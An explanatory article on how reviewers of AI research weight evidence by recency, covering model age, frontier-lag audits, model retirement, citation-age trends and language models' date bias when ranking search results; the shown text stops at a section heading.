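# Recency selection in reviews of AI safety evidence

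## What does it mean to select evidence by recency?

Recency selection is the practice of choosing or weighting studies by how new they are. Everyone who reviews research does some of it, sometimes with good reason. It is especially tempting in research on artificial intelligence (AI), because developers keep replacing the systems that researchers have tested, and readers may reasonably wonder whether a study of a retired model is still useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) illustrates the problem with two sentences. The first, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", records a past result for one OpenAI language model, and no later release can make it false. The second, "Large language models achieve 68%", doesn't specify a date or model, so readers take it to be about whatever models they can use today. A single better model makes it wrong, even if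 nobody has found a mistake in the experiment.

Writers can easily produce undated sentences like this in good faith. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a made-up but typical example. A clinical study tests GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, without step-by-step reasoning, tools or web search. Its abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and the claim then ends up in policy documents. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts in this literature state their conclusions about "AI" as a category.

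A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so every frontier model eventually stops being one. A successor is a later model from the same developer and family. For example, GPT-5 is a successor to GPT-4o.

### The documents that sum up evidence

Most readers meet AI research through somebody's summary of it, and the summaries differ a good deal in how their writers collect studies.

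Systematic reviews use the strictest method. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) defines a systematic review as one that uses explicit methods to collect and combine the findings on a clearly stated question. The reviewers set their question and criteria, search several databases in a way others could repeat, and screen every record they find against the criteria. In a living systematic review, they keep updating the review as new studies appear.

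A rapid review is a systematic review done faster by omitting or shortening steps. For example, reviewers might search fewer databases or have one person do screening that two would otherwise do independently. *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer‐Streit, 2026) gives a time range of a few weeks to six months.

An expert assessment depends more on people's judgement than on a search strategy. The best-known example in AI safety, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, as did senior researchers and reviewers from industry and civil society, but the writing team had full discretion over the content.

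A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose that AI developers adopt it too. The developer starts with a claim about one system and then looks for evidence to support it. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. One of the open problems they listed was how far arguments and evaluations generalise, which a developer needs to know before relying on a test result from an older model.

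The last type of document is the policy brief, which presents findings and recommendations to non-specialists in a short form. *Guidelines and recommendations for preparing policy briefs from research into policy-making* (Derstroff, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 pieces of guidance on writing briefs and found that the most common recommended length was two to eight pages. Readers often can't tell how the evidence in a brief was found. *Components and methodology of evidence briefs for policy* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 briefs, most of them on health, and found that only 17 described their search sources. It also cites an earlier study of 129 health briefs, of which 18% reported a database search.

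### Where date comes in

Reviewers can favor recent evidence when they search for studies, set the inclusion rule, weight each study, and choose what goes in the summary.

The usual way to select by recency during a search is a date restriction, a rule that excludes studies published before (or after) a set date. Most databases can apply one in a single click. *Searching for studies (C24-C38)*, part of the standards of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, allows a date limit on the search only if the review's inclusion rule also has one. Reviewers should apply such limits only if relevant studies could not have appeared at any other time, for example because the treatment did not exist yet. They must also run or rerun their searches within the 12 months before publication and screen the results. For rapid reviews, Garritty and colleagues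 accept date filters if the reviewers justify them clearly. In practice, many rapid reviews go back five, seven or ten years without giving a reason.

An inclusion rule can contain the same date cut-off as a search filter. Reviewers normally count the records they screen and reject, so their tally includes studies that fail the inclusion rule but not those the search filter removed. This is a good reason for Cochrane to insist that the filter and the rule should match.

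Page and colleagues give a model justification for a date limit, in which a review might include only studies from 2000 onward because a medical device first became available that year. Some AI topics also have a natural starting date. No study from 2021 could have tested today's reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A review of whether language models give in to user pressure has no such date, so a cut-off there needs a different justification. The two studies of policy briefs made different choices. Song and colleagues included only briefs from the previous five years. A cut-off saves little work when old material is scarce, and Derstroff and colleagues set no date limit because a preliminary search suggested that most of the material dated from about 2010 onward.

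A reviewer who includes an old study can still give it less weight. This is harder to spot than a cut-off because it is rarely stated as a number and more often implied by a phrase like "early work suggested". Iacono argues against any fixed rate of discount because the number of days elapsed does not measure how much a result has changed. He would have reviewers ask which part of a conclusion depends on closeness to the current system. That seems right, though it requires more knowledge than checking a date. Garritty and colleagues argue similarly that when reviewers reuse someone else's systematic review, the date of its last search matters more than its publication date, and that how old is too old depends on how fast the field moves.

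Recency selection can also happen in the summary, the only part that many readers will see. Of the guidance documents that Derstroff and colleagues collected, 11 advise a maximum of between one and seven references. A writer who has room for five sources and picks the latest paper on each point is selecting by recency, even without having adopted a rule to do so.

One way to select evidence by recency is replacement, where a new result takes the place of an old one. The *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering tasks, up from about 40% in late 2024. Because the update gives both figures, readers can see an improvement that would be hidden if the new figure had silently replaced the old one.

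A reader who has both figures can also ask why they differ. Much of the rise from 40% to 60% is presumably drift, a real change over time in the quantity being measured, because models got better at programming. But the same update cites an analysis that found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and the benchmark's problems, which suggests that the models had memorised some of the questions in training. Any part of the rise that comes from memorising is measurement error and makes the newer figure less trustworthy than the older one.

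The other habit is the "what has changed" format. In his foreword to the October 2025 update, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, wrote that AI moves too quickly for a single yearly publication. The update therefore covers areas where especially significant changes had occurred since January 2025. The full edition of February 2026 has a page before the executive summary that lists seven key developments since the previous edition. Returning readers need something like this, but a result that held up all year has no natural place on such a page, even if much depends on it.

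### Publication age, model age and claim currency

All the date rules so far work on publication age, the time since a study appeared. For AI there is another quantity to consider. Model age is the time between a model's release and the appearance of the study that tested it. The two add up:

time since the model's release = publication age + model age

A filter on publication date limits only the first term on the right. Iacono found three preprints (papers posted before peer review) dated 15 July 2026 whose newest models were, by his estimate, between 455 and 722 days old. The oldest of these models came out in July 2024. A reviewer who accepts only papers from 2026 would include the preprint on that model but exclude a paper from late August 2025 on GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, even though GPT-5 is a year newer. These are not isolated cases. Across the 40 studies in Iacono's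 audit, which he picked for variety and not as a representative sample, the median model age was 281 days.

Filtering on model age would help, but it would not be enough either. Developers often release a strong and a weak version of a model at about the same time, and Gringras and Salahshoor use the term tier lag for studies that tested the weaker one when the stronger was available. Such a study can have a low model age and still test a system well short of the frontier. Iacono points out that a product can also change while keeping its name, because a developer may alter the tools, the search function or the amount of reasoning behind a label such as "ChatGPT". Most of the studies he audited did not identify the exact version they tested.

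Reviewers want to know a claim's currency, which is how far the evidence still supports a conclusion after models, tools or products have changed. Claim currency applies to a single conclusion, and one paper can contain several that become outdated at different rates. For example, a study of an AI tutor might report the tutor's score on an algebra test and how readily students trusted its mistakes. The score may not hold for the next release, while the finding about trust may change little. A high model age therefore does not show that a conclusion is out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor write of their own results that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They measured how old and how weak the tested models were, but did not rerun any of the studies.

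Without reruns, claim currency is only a guess. A bridge test reruns a small, chosen part of an old study on a newer model to see whether the study's conclusion holds. In Iacono's version, the researchers choose the cases in advance and favour those most able to overturn the conclusion, such as borderline items, important failures and safety-critical examples. They then publish the outcome as a dated addition and leave the original analysis unchanged. The idea is attractive and takes little effort, but Iacono leaves it to future work to establish whether a small bridge test predicts what a full rerun would find.

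### Bias, amnesia or neither

"Recency selection" is a descriptive label, but researchers who study citations mostly use terms that imply a judgment. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) trace the title phrase to Garfield in 1980 and use it for the tendency to cite too little of the good, relevant work from more than a few years ago. They also use the term "recency bias". *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of some 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, has "citational amnesia" in its title.

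Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, accept that reference lists in AI have become much younger but reject the claim that this shows a bias. They see it as the expected pattern in fields that produce new knowledge at ever shorter intervals. Wahle and colleagues themselves grant that some forgetting is useful because it makes room for new ideas, and that only experts can judge how much good work has been lost. Calling every preference for new studies a bias therefore presumes a loss that nobody has yet measured.

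Time-lag bias is a narrower term, and in this case the word "bias" is accurate. It is the distortion that arises when researchers or journals publish some kinds of results sooner than others. If striking results come out sooner than dull ones, the newest studies on any question will be an unrepresentative sample of what researchers have found, and a reviewer who favours them will reproduce that distortion.

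### Two opposite errors

Selecting by recency can wrongly exclude a durable finding, a result that keeps its direction when researchers test the same question on later generations of models. In a parallel case from medicine, Page and colleagues quote from a review, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, of whether distancing, face masks and eye protection reduce infection. The review included evidence on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS as well as on the new virus. A cut-off at the end of 2019 would have excluded what doctors had learned from the two earlier outbreaks, though it might have seemed justified because nobody could have studied COVID-19 before it existed. Whether relevant studies could have appeared before a given date depends on what the reviewer considers relevant, and the same is true of a study of GPT-4o when the question is about GPT-5.

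The opposite error is to keep a result that is out of date. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. Models from early 2024 could answer fewer than 5% of them, and by August 2025 the best models answered about 26%, according to the October 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues. Both figures are now out of date. A policy brief from that autumn that still presented the first figure as current would have misinformed its readers, even though the experiment behind it was sound.

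No cut-off date protects against both errors. A later date removes more expired results but also more durable findings, and an earlier one keeps more of both. Iacono notes that a study 500 days old may remain authoritative about the system it tested, while a benchmark result 20 days old may already mislead if it is presented as a fact about "AI". Readers can catch an expired claim more easily than a missing study, because the claim is on the page and anyone with access to a current model can test it. They can notice a missing study only if they already know it exists.

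## How quickly do results about AI models go out of date?

The best argument for preferring recent evidence is that most studies of AI models describe systems that already have successors. In 2026, several groups of researchers audited the literature and found that the tested models were old. The audits measured the age of the models, but a reviewer who wants to set a study aside also needs to know whether its conclusions still hold for newer models.

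### How old the tested models are

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, from 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other, with people or with some other standard. For each publication, she counted the days between the release of the newest model tested and the paper's first appearance online. The median was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026.

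The rise after 2023 is partly an artefact. Gabashvili points out that a model from late 2022 could not be very old when a 2023 paper on it appeared. She also changed how she found papers. Nearly all those from 2023 came from existing systematic reviews, while nearly all those from 2026 came from new searches. The lag of about a year and a half in 2025 and 2026 is therefore more trustworthy than the rise. In one in ten papers from 2026, the newest model tested was at least about three and a half years old.

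Although the median stopped rising in 2025, the share of papers that appeared after the release of a successor kept growing, from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026 (690 of the 711 papers for which Gabashvili could identify a successor). This criterion is easy to meet, because she counted any later release in the same line as a successor, whether or not it was better at the task in question.

Gabashvili's figures match those of *Publishing at the Speed of a Moving Target* (Kim, Landman and Sundaram, 2026), which she cites for comparison. Kim and colleagues looked at 5,343 medical papers and found that the newest model in each was a median of 14.2 months old at publication. Newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. When Gabashvili restricted her sample to health research, she also got a median of 14.2 months.

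*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), another medical audit, found a steeper rise. Its authors searched PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and retrieved 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. Over that period, the time from the release of the newest model named in a paper to the paper's publication rose from four months to about eighteen (1.33 to 6.08 quarters). This lag grows whenever researchers keep testing the same models, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how much it would have grown if the mix of models had never changed. Researchers' switch to newer models offset only 56% of that growth.

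The median model age in Iacono's small audit is lower, at 281 days, mainly because 14 of his 40 papers were preprints. The preprints had a median model age of 56 days, compared with 395 for the journal articles. But preprints can also use older models, as the three from July 2026 in his audit did.

### Why the models are old

Peer review explains less than half of the delay between a model's release and the publication of results about it. In the 545 journal articles for which Gabashvili had usable submission dates, the newest model was a median of 299 days old at submission, and the journal took a median of 137 days to publish. Of the 494 articles published after a successor model's release, 80.6% had also been submitted after it. Her data don't show the reasons for the delay before submission. The researchers may have been slow to adopt new models or to write up their results, or another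 journal may have rejected the paper first.

Preprints studied newer models even when Gabashvili compared them with journal manuscripts at submission. She estimated the difference at about 109 days, adjusting for the year and for how she had found the paper. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis with more adjustments, so it may reflect the kinds of study that people post as preprints.

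The age of the models tested also varies with study design. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models a median of 4.6 quarters (more than a year) older than other studies did. They attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the time that trials take. About 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family. Among studies of families still under development, trials tested models no older than those in other studies.

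Only 2.5% of the records had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and a strict limit on model age would remove a larger share of these studies than of the weaker ones.

### Distance from the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor measured models' capability rather than their age, because age doesn't show whether researchers tested a developer's weaker model. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidates. A language model then screened the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that reported a numerical result from testing a named model on a task in medicine, law, programming or another applied field.

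To compare the models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from scores on many benchmarks. Not every model has taken the same tests, so a simple average would be unfair. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. A good score on a hard benchmark then counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between models have a meaning. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated:

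gap = index of the best model available on the test date − index of the best model the paper tested

Among the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be measured, the best model in a paper was a median of 10.45 points behind the frontier, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, so the models in papers improved at roughly two-thirds of the frontier's pace. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024.

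The figure of 10.45 depends heavily on when the tests took place, and few papers give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor could read the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those stated when the testing happened. For the rest, they assumed that it happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. An earlier test date means a weaker frontier to compare against, and so a smaller gap. They tried several delays:

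| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

The median gap was only 3.52 points for the 746 papers that stated a test date and had a model in the index, which needed no assumed publication delay. One likely reason is that papers take longer to appear than the 180 days assumed for the others. If the assumed delay is a year, the whole sample has almost the same gap as these 746. But all 746 also had a readable full text, and such papers came more often from 2023 and 2024. The median gap for papers from 2024 was 2.21 points. Authors who record a test date may also take more care to pick a current model. The audit doesn't separate these explanations.

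Judging by the smaller figure, many researchers seem to have tested something close to the best model available at the time. But the frontier advanced before their papers were published. The top row of the table, 14.84 points, is roughly the gap on the day a paper came out, and that gap has grown since.

Papers that name only "ChatGPT" add more uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor treated them as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. If they instead assume the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap for the whole sample falls to 2.21 points. If they leave out every paper with such a mention, the median gap is 7.49 points. In 189 cases, the full text showed which model the researchers had used. That model was closer to the frontier than the assumed model in 119 cases and equally far from the frontier in the other 70.

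The gap stayed above zero under all these assumptions and on two other rankings of models, one of which is based on people's votes between pairs of answers. So it is safe to say that the typical paper tested a weaker model than the best one available. The size of the gap is much less certain, and it varies by type of publication. The median was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for arXiv preprints.

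That difference matters for AI safety because much of the research appears as preprints. None of the audits examined safety research separately, and most concentrate on medicine. Evidence in AI safety reviews is probably less dated than one would expect from the headline numbers, but nobody has checked.

### Conclusions about "AI" in general

An old result does little harm if readers know which model it is about, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about AI in general. They used a language model to classify the abstracts and corrected the estimate for its errors on 231 papers that two people had also coded. The odds of such wording rose by a factor of 1.23 with each year of publication, while the tested models fell further behind.

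Some of this wording may be justified. A team that finds the same weakness in ten current models from five developers has grounds to generalize about language models. The audit puts that team's paper in the same class as one that tested a single cheap model.

Gringras and Salahshoor also counted the papers with three faults at once: a tested model at least 12 points behind the frontier, a general conclusion drawn without comparing the model to people, and a flaw in how the test was run or described, such as not saying whether the model could use tools. Of the 8,921 papers in which a human comparison would be expected, 8.9% had all three faults, and these are the papers a reviewer should worry about most.

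Even a full paper may not make clear what a general claim rests on. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of the abstracts and 21.2% of the full texts reported whether it was on. This setting can matter as much as the model's name, because the same model may fail a problem with reasoning off and solve it with reasoning on.

### Models that nobody can test again

Commercial developers eventually switch off their old models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) looked up the retirement dates of the 50 models that appear most often in biomedical abstracts. They counted 8,931 mentions of these models in 5,242 papers, counting each paper once for each model it used. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. The median time from publication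 to retirement was 538 days.

Only 2.9% of mentions were of models that had already been retired when the paper came out, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that used it were published after its retirement. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, the most frequently mentioned model, for retirement on 23 October 2026, and GPT-5 for 11 December 2026.

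Once a model is retired, nobody can repeat the original experiment to look for mistakes. That is a fair reason to trust a surprising old result a little less, especially if only one team ever obtained it. Retirement also makes it harder to measure change. If a new model gets a better score on the questions from an old study, part of the difference might come from new settings or more generous marking. A bridge test, which tests both models in the same way, would show how much of the improvement came from the model, so it is best done before the old model is retired.

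Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone who keeps a copy can run the same model years later. Open-weight models accounted for 12.2% of the mentions, compared with 77.7% for commercial models that only the developer can run. Wolfrath and colleagues note that developers may also update a commercial model without announcing it, and such updates would not show up in the retirement dates.

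### How long scientists keep using a model

Trişović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, studied a different kind of ageing, namely how long scientists keep using a model as a research tool, for instance to classify documents or extract data. She followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cite them. She used a language model to separate passing references from actual use, and it classified 22,504 of the papers as using a model.

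Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time during which its yearly use stays at or above half of its peak. Use typically rises after release, reaches a peak and then declines. For models from 2019 the peak came 4.0 years after release, and for models from 2023 it came after 1.5 years. To estimate the trend in lifespan, she fitted the equation

log(lifespan) = a + b × release year

Her estimate of b means that lifespan is 23% shorter for each later year of release. If that continued, lifespan would halve in less than three years. The time to peak use shrank faster, by 27% a year.

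Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, because they had no peak to measure. Leaving them out could make recent models look more short-lived than they are. She tested for this bias by requiring a longer record of use, and the trend weakened only slightly.

Scientists drop a model when they find a better or cheaper one, but what they learned with the old one may still be true, so these lifespans are not the lifespans of findings. Her results do suggest that researchers have less and less time to learn a model's weaknesses before most of them move to another.

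### Does an old model make a conclusion wrong?

In public debate, people often dismiss a study just because the models it tested are old. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, from February 2026, describes an Oxford University study which found that AI often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how they asked their questions. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose objected that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time of the article, ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life", because a new system may soon outperform or invalidate the result.

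A finding about an older chatbot can still hold for a more capable one. The Oxford finding might not hold for a newer chatbot, perhaps because the chatbot asks follow-up questions when a user leaves out an important symptom. But a newer chatbot might also know more medicine and still give poor advice to people who describe their symptoms badly. Finding out would require repeating the study with the newer chatbot, and the article mentions no such rerun.

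Some results go out of date quickly. Iacono quotes OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, on which GPT-4o solved 33.2% and GPT-5, released fifteen months later, solved 74.9%. The testing setup also changed, so not all of the gain is due to the model. Even so, anyone who concluded from GPT-4o that language models fail at most such tasks would have been wrong about the best model available in August 2025.

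As models become more capable, a study that found they could not do something may soon be out of date, while a study that found they could will usually still hold. It is harder to predict which way safety findings will change, and only retests on later models can show what has changed.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions had larger gaps, as they should tend to if old models were behind many of the negative verdicts in the literature. The gaps in these papers were 0.29 points smaller than in papers with positive conclusions, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger. This is weak evidence against the idea that old models explain the negative conclusions. It can't settle the question, because papers with different conclusions also tested different tasks.

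The audits show that papers usually test models that already have successors, and that about half of the abstracts word their conclusions so broadly that readers can't tell. A study of GPT-4o alone is therefore not enough to support the sentence "AI cannot do this" in a new policy brief, though the study may still be right about GPT-4o and perhaps about later models too.

There is still no good estimate of how quickly conclusions go out of date. The "half-lives" in Iacono's title are a metaphor, and he doesn't estimate a rate of decay. To measure the rate, researchers would have to take a representative sample of old studies, rerun them on current models and count how many conclusions changed. Authors rarely retest their own results. Only three of the 40 papers in Iacono's audit clearly included a retest of any result on a successor model.

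## How strongly do AI researchers and AI search tools favour recent papers?

Several studies have found that AI researchers cite newer work than they did ten years ago, and newer work than researchers in most other fields do. It is harder to tell whether they are overlooking useful older papers. Reviewers may also ask AI models to rank search results or suggest references, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether the models favour new or old papers.

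### Measuring the age of citations

The age of a citation is the difference between two publication years:

age of citation = year of the citing paper − year of the cited paper

Researchers average citation age over a paper's reference list, then over all the papers in a field. For example, a 2020 paper that cites one paper from 2010 and one from 2000 has a mean citation age of 15 years. A few very old references can raise the mean a lot, so some studies also give the median, or the share of citations that go to papers at least ten years old.

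The share of old references can fall even if authors cite as many old papers as before, because they may also cite more new ones. It therefore helps to know the number of old references too.

### Fewer old papers or more new ones?

Most of the evidence is about natural language processing, because the Association for Computational Linguistics keeps a free archive of the field's papers, the ACL Anthology. In *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, Bollmann and Elliott (2020) extracted about 265,000 citations from 8,722 papers published at its main conferences and in two journals between 2010 and 2019. The mean citation age fell from 7.69 years in 2013 to 5.53 in 2019, and the median fell from six years to three. But reference lists also got longer, and most of the added references were to papers no more than three years old. The average 2019 paper cited about as many works aged 15 years or more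 as the average 2010 paper.

In every year after 2010, more than half of the citations to work at least 15 years old went to papers that nobody in the sample had cited in 2010. One of these was the 1997 paper on long short-term memory, a type of neural network. It was first cited in the sample in 2014, and by 2019 it was the third most cited of the old papers.

Bollmann and Elliott also divided the number of different old papers cited by the total number of citations to them. This ratio fell after 2013, and they concluded that authors were drawing on a smaller variety of old work. The fall is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the ratio tends to drop in any growing sample as repeat citations accumulate, and the number of papers in their sample grew by 42% in 2018 and 34% in 2019.

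*Forgotten Knowledge* covers the whole Anthology up to 2021. About 62% of citations went to papers from the previous five years and about 17% to papers more than ten years old. Papers from the year before were cited most, and the number of citations to older papers halved with about every four additional years of age.

The share of citations to papers at least ten years old fell from a record high of about 30% in 2014 to about 17.5% in 2021. Over the same period, the average number of references per paper rose by 42%, so the number of old references per paper fell by only about a sixth (0.175 × 1.42 ≈ 0.25, compared with 0.30). Most of the fall in the share therefore came from added references to newer papers.

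Wahle and colleagues compared language processing and machine learning with 20 broader fields. They sampled papers from OpenAlex, which lists about 240 million, taking 1% of each field or 30,000 papers, whichever was larger. Language processing had the lowest mean citation age, at 9.44 years, compared with 9.47 for medicine, 9.63 for machine learning and 14.90 for history, which had the highest. The figure for language processing is well above the 6.01 years in *Forgotten Knowledge*, probably because OpenAlex assigns nearly a million papers to the field. Comparing trends across these studies is therefore safer than comparing levels.

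Wahle and colleagues report that citation age in language processing had fallen by 12.8% from its peak, and in machine learning by 5.5%. They also give 12.8% as the fall in the share of citations more than ten years old, so it isn't clear which of the two they measured. That share fell by an average of 2.2% across the 20 fields. Papers from companies such as Google and Microsoft had a mean citation age of five to seven years, compared with as high as 12 for papers from universities.

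The decline in citation age seemed to have stopped by 2022, but it may have resumed since. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the mean citation age of language-processing preprints fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 6.13 in 2021, then was 6.15 in 2022. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025 and found average citation ages of 2.25 to 3.07 years, depending on the reason for the citation. Its method differs from that of the earlier studies, but the difference is probably too small to explain such low averages.

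None of these studies treats AI safety as a separate field, so their figures for language processing and machine learning are only a rough guide to how safety researchers cite.

### Growth in the number of papers

When a field grows quickly, a large part of its literature is recent, and this lowers citation age even if authors have no preference for new work. Suppose that authors picked their references at random from everything their field had ever published, and that its yearly output had always grown at a constant rate g. Then:

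average age of citations = 1/g

If authors chose at random which earlier papers to cite, the average citation would be 10 years old in a literature growing 10% a year and 5 years old in one growing 20% a year. The difference would be due to growth alone. Real authors don't choose at random, but a study of citation age still has to take growth into account.

Nguyen and Eger counted about 3,000 AI submissions to the preprint server arXiv in 2013 and 37,626 in 2022. Over the same period, citation age rose from 10.34 to 13.66 years in a branch of particle physics and from 14.93 to 17.17 in a branch of mathematics. In the four areas of computer science they examined outside AI, citation age fell by only 4% on average.

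Wahle and colleagues tried to remove the effect of growth with an adjusted measure:

adjusted age = mean citation age / log(number of papers + 1)

On this measure, the age of cited work in language processing fell by 10.4% instead of 12.8%, and they concluded that growth does not explain the preference for recent work. But the formula controls poorly for growth. Its denominator rises when a field publishes more papers, so the adjusted age falls even if authors keep citing work of the same age. In a growing field, the adjustment should make the decline look larger. The 10.4% therefore can't be treated as the part of the decline that growth doesn't explain.

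*Forgotten Knowledge* found that citation age in language processing tended to be higher in years with more papers between 2000 and 2010 (a correlation of 0.65), but lower in such years between 2010 and 2020 (−0.47). More papers don't always go with younger references, so something else probably changed in the second decade. The paper attributes the change mainly to the spread of deep neural networks. Faster growth in the number of papers may also have contributed. Researchers could find out how much by comparing the age of the cited papers with the age of all the papers that could have been cited at the time.

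### Replacement, textbooks and forgetting

Authors have good reasons to stop citing old papers. One is that new methods replace old ones. Someone who built a translation system in 2020 had little need to cite the statistical techniques that neural networks had displaced. The figures from Wahle and colleagues fit this explanation, because authors still cite old work in subjects where it stays useful. The engineering work that language-processing papers cite is 4.1 years old on average, while the mathematics or linguistics work they cite is about 13 years old. Bollmann and Elliott add that some research areas, such as the analysis of social media, did not exist 15 years earlier.

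An old result can also become so well known that authors stop citing it. Engineers use Newton's laws of motion without citing Newton, and students learn the basic methods of machine learning from textbooks. But some successful papers are still cited often. The 2002 paper that introduced BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, received 250 citations in 2019 in Bollmann and Elliott's sample, more than any other old paper.

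Reference lists alone can't distinguish these explanations from forgetting, but other data could. If old results are now in textbooks, a search of full texts should find many papers that mention them without citing them. If replacement is the cause, citations should fall for methods that newer ones have outperformed and hold steady for findings that nobody has overturned. To detect forgetting, experts would have to read a sample of new papers and list the relevant older work that is missing.

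*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives an example of what the experts might find. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to behave as people want. The creators of one test for these models had concluded that hard translation comparisons called for more sophisticated mechanisms. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small model from 2022 that scores translations, on the same comparisons. It scored 86 against GPT-4o's 80 on translations from English into Chinese, and 68 against 61 on translations into German, but it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. A useful tool for part of the problem therefore already existed, but it came from research on evaluation metrics, a neighbouring field that reward-model researchers seldom cite. Since the tool was only three years old, the separation between the fields probably explains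 the omission better than the tool's age does.

### AI models that rank search results

Many AI search tools collect documents with a fast keyword search and then have a language model rank them. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a publication date affects this ranking. Seven models each ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries from two standard test collections. Fang and colleagues then added an invented date to the start of each passage, leaving the text unchanged, and had each model rank the passages again. The passage ranked first got a date in 1926, the next one 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the passage ranked last.

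In a second experiment, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated as equally relevant. The researchers then dated each model's choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked the model to choose again.

| Model | Top ten newer by (2021 collection) | Top ten newer by (2022 collection) | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.24 years | 2.97 years | not tested |
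| GPT-4 | 1.32 years | 1.86 years | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 years | 1.40 years | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91 years | 4.78 years | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.80 years | 2.18 years | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.05 years | 2.79 years | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.82 years | 1.46 years | 8.9% |

Every model's top ten became newer, but the rankings from each developer's larger models changed less than those from its smaller ones. Some passages moved far, one by 95 places.

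The shifts in years depend on how Fang and colleagues spaced the dates. Neighbouring passages were one year apart, so a shift of 4.78 years means that the passages in the new top ten originally ranked 4.78 places lower on average. With dates one month apart, the same reordering would have produced a shift of less than five months.

The design also exaggerates the effect. The best passages always got the oldest dates, so any change in which passages are in the top ten makes the top ten newer, whatever the cause. Adding a line of text to each passage might itself change the order a little, and a comparison run with the same date on every passage would show how much. The second experiment has a similar weakness, because a model may not choose consistently between two equally good passages. Giving the recent date to the passage the model had already chosen would show how often it switches for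 reasons other than a preference for recent dates. The dates probably did influence the models, but by less than the table suggests.

Even a real preference for the newer passage is reasonable when two passages are equally relevant, especially if the question is about current prices or the latest version of a product. Ranking a weaker study above a stronger one because it is newer would be more worrying, but Fang and colleagues did not test pairs of unequal relevance.

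All seven models also have successors by now. The larger models were less affected, so current models may be even less affected, but this is a guess. The second experiment would be an easy way to test whether the results carry over to current models, since it needs only pairs of passages and two invented dates.

### References that AI models suggest

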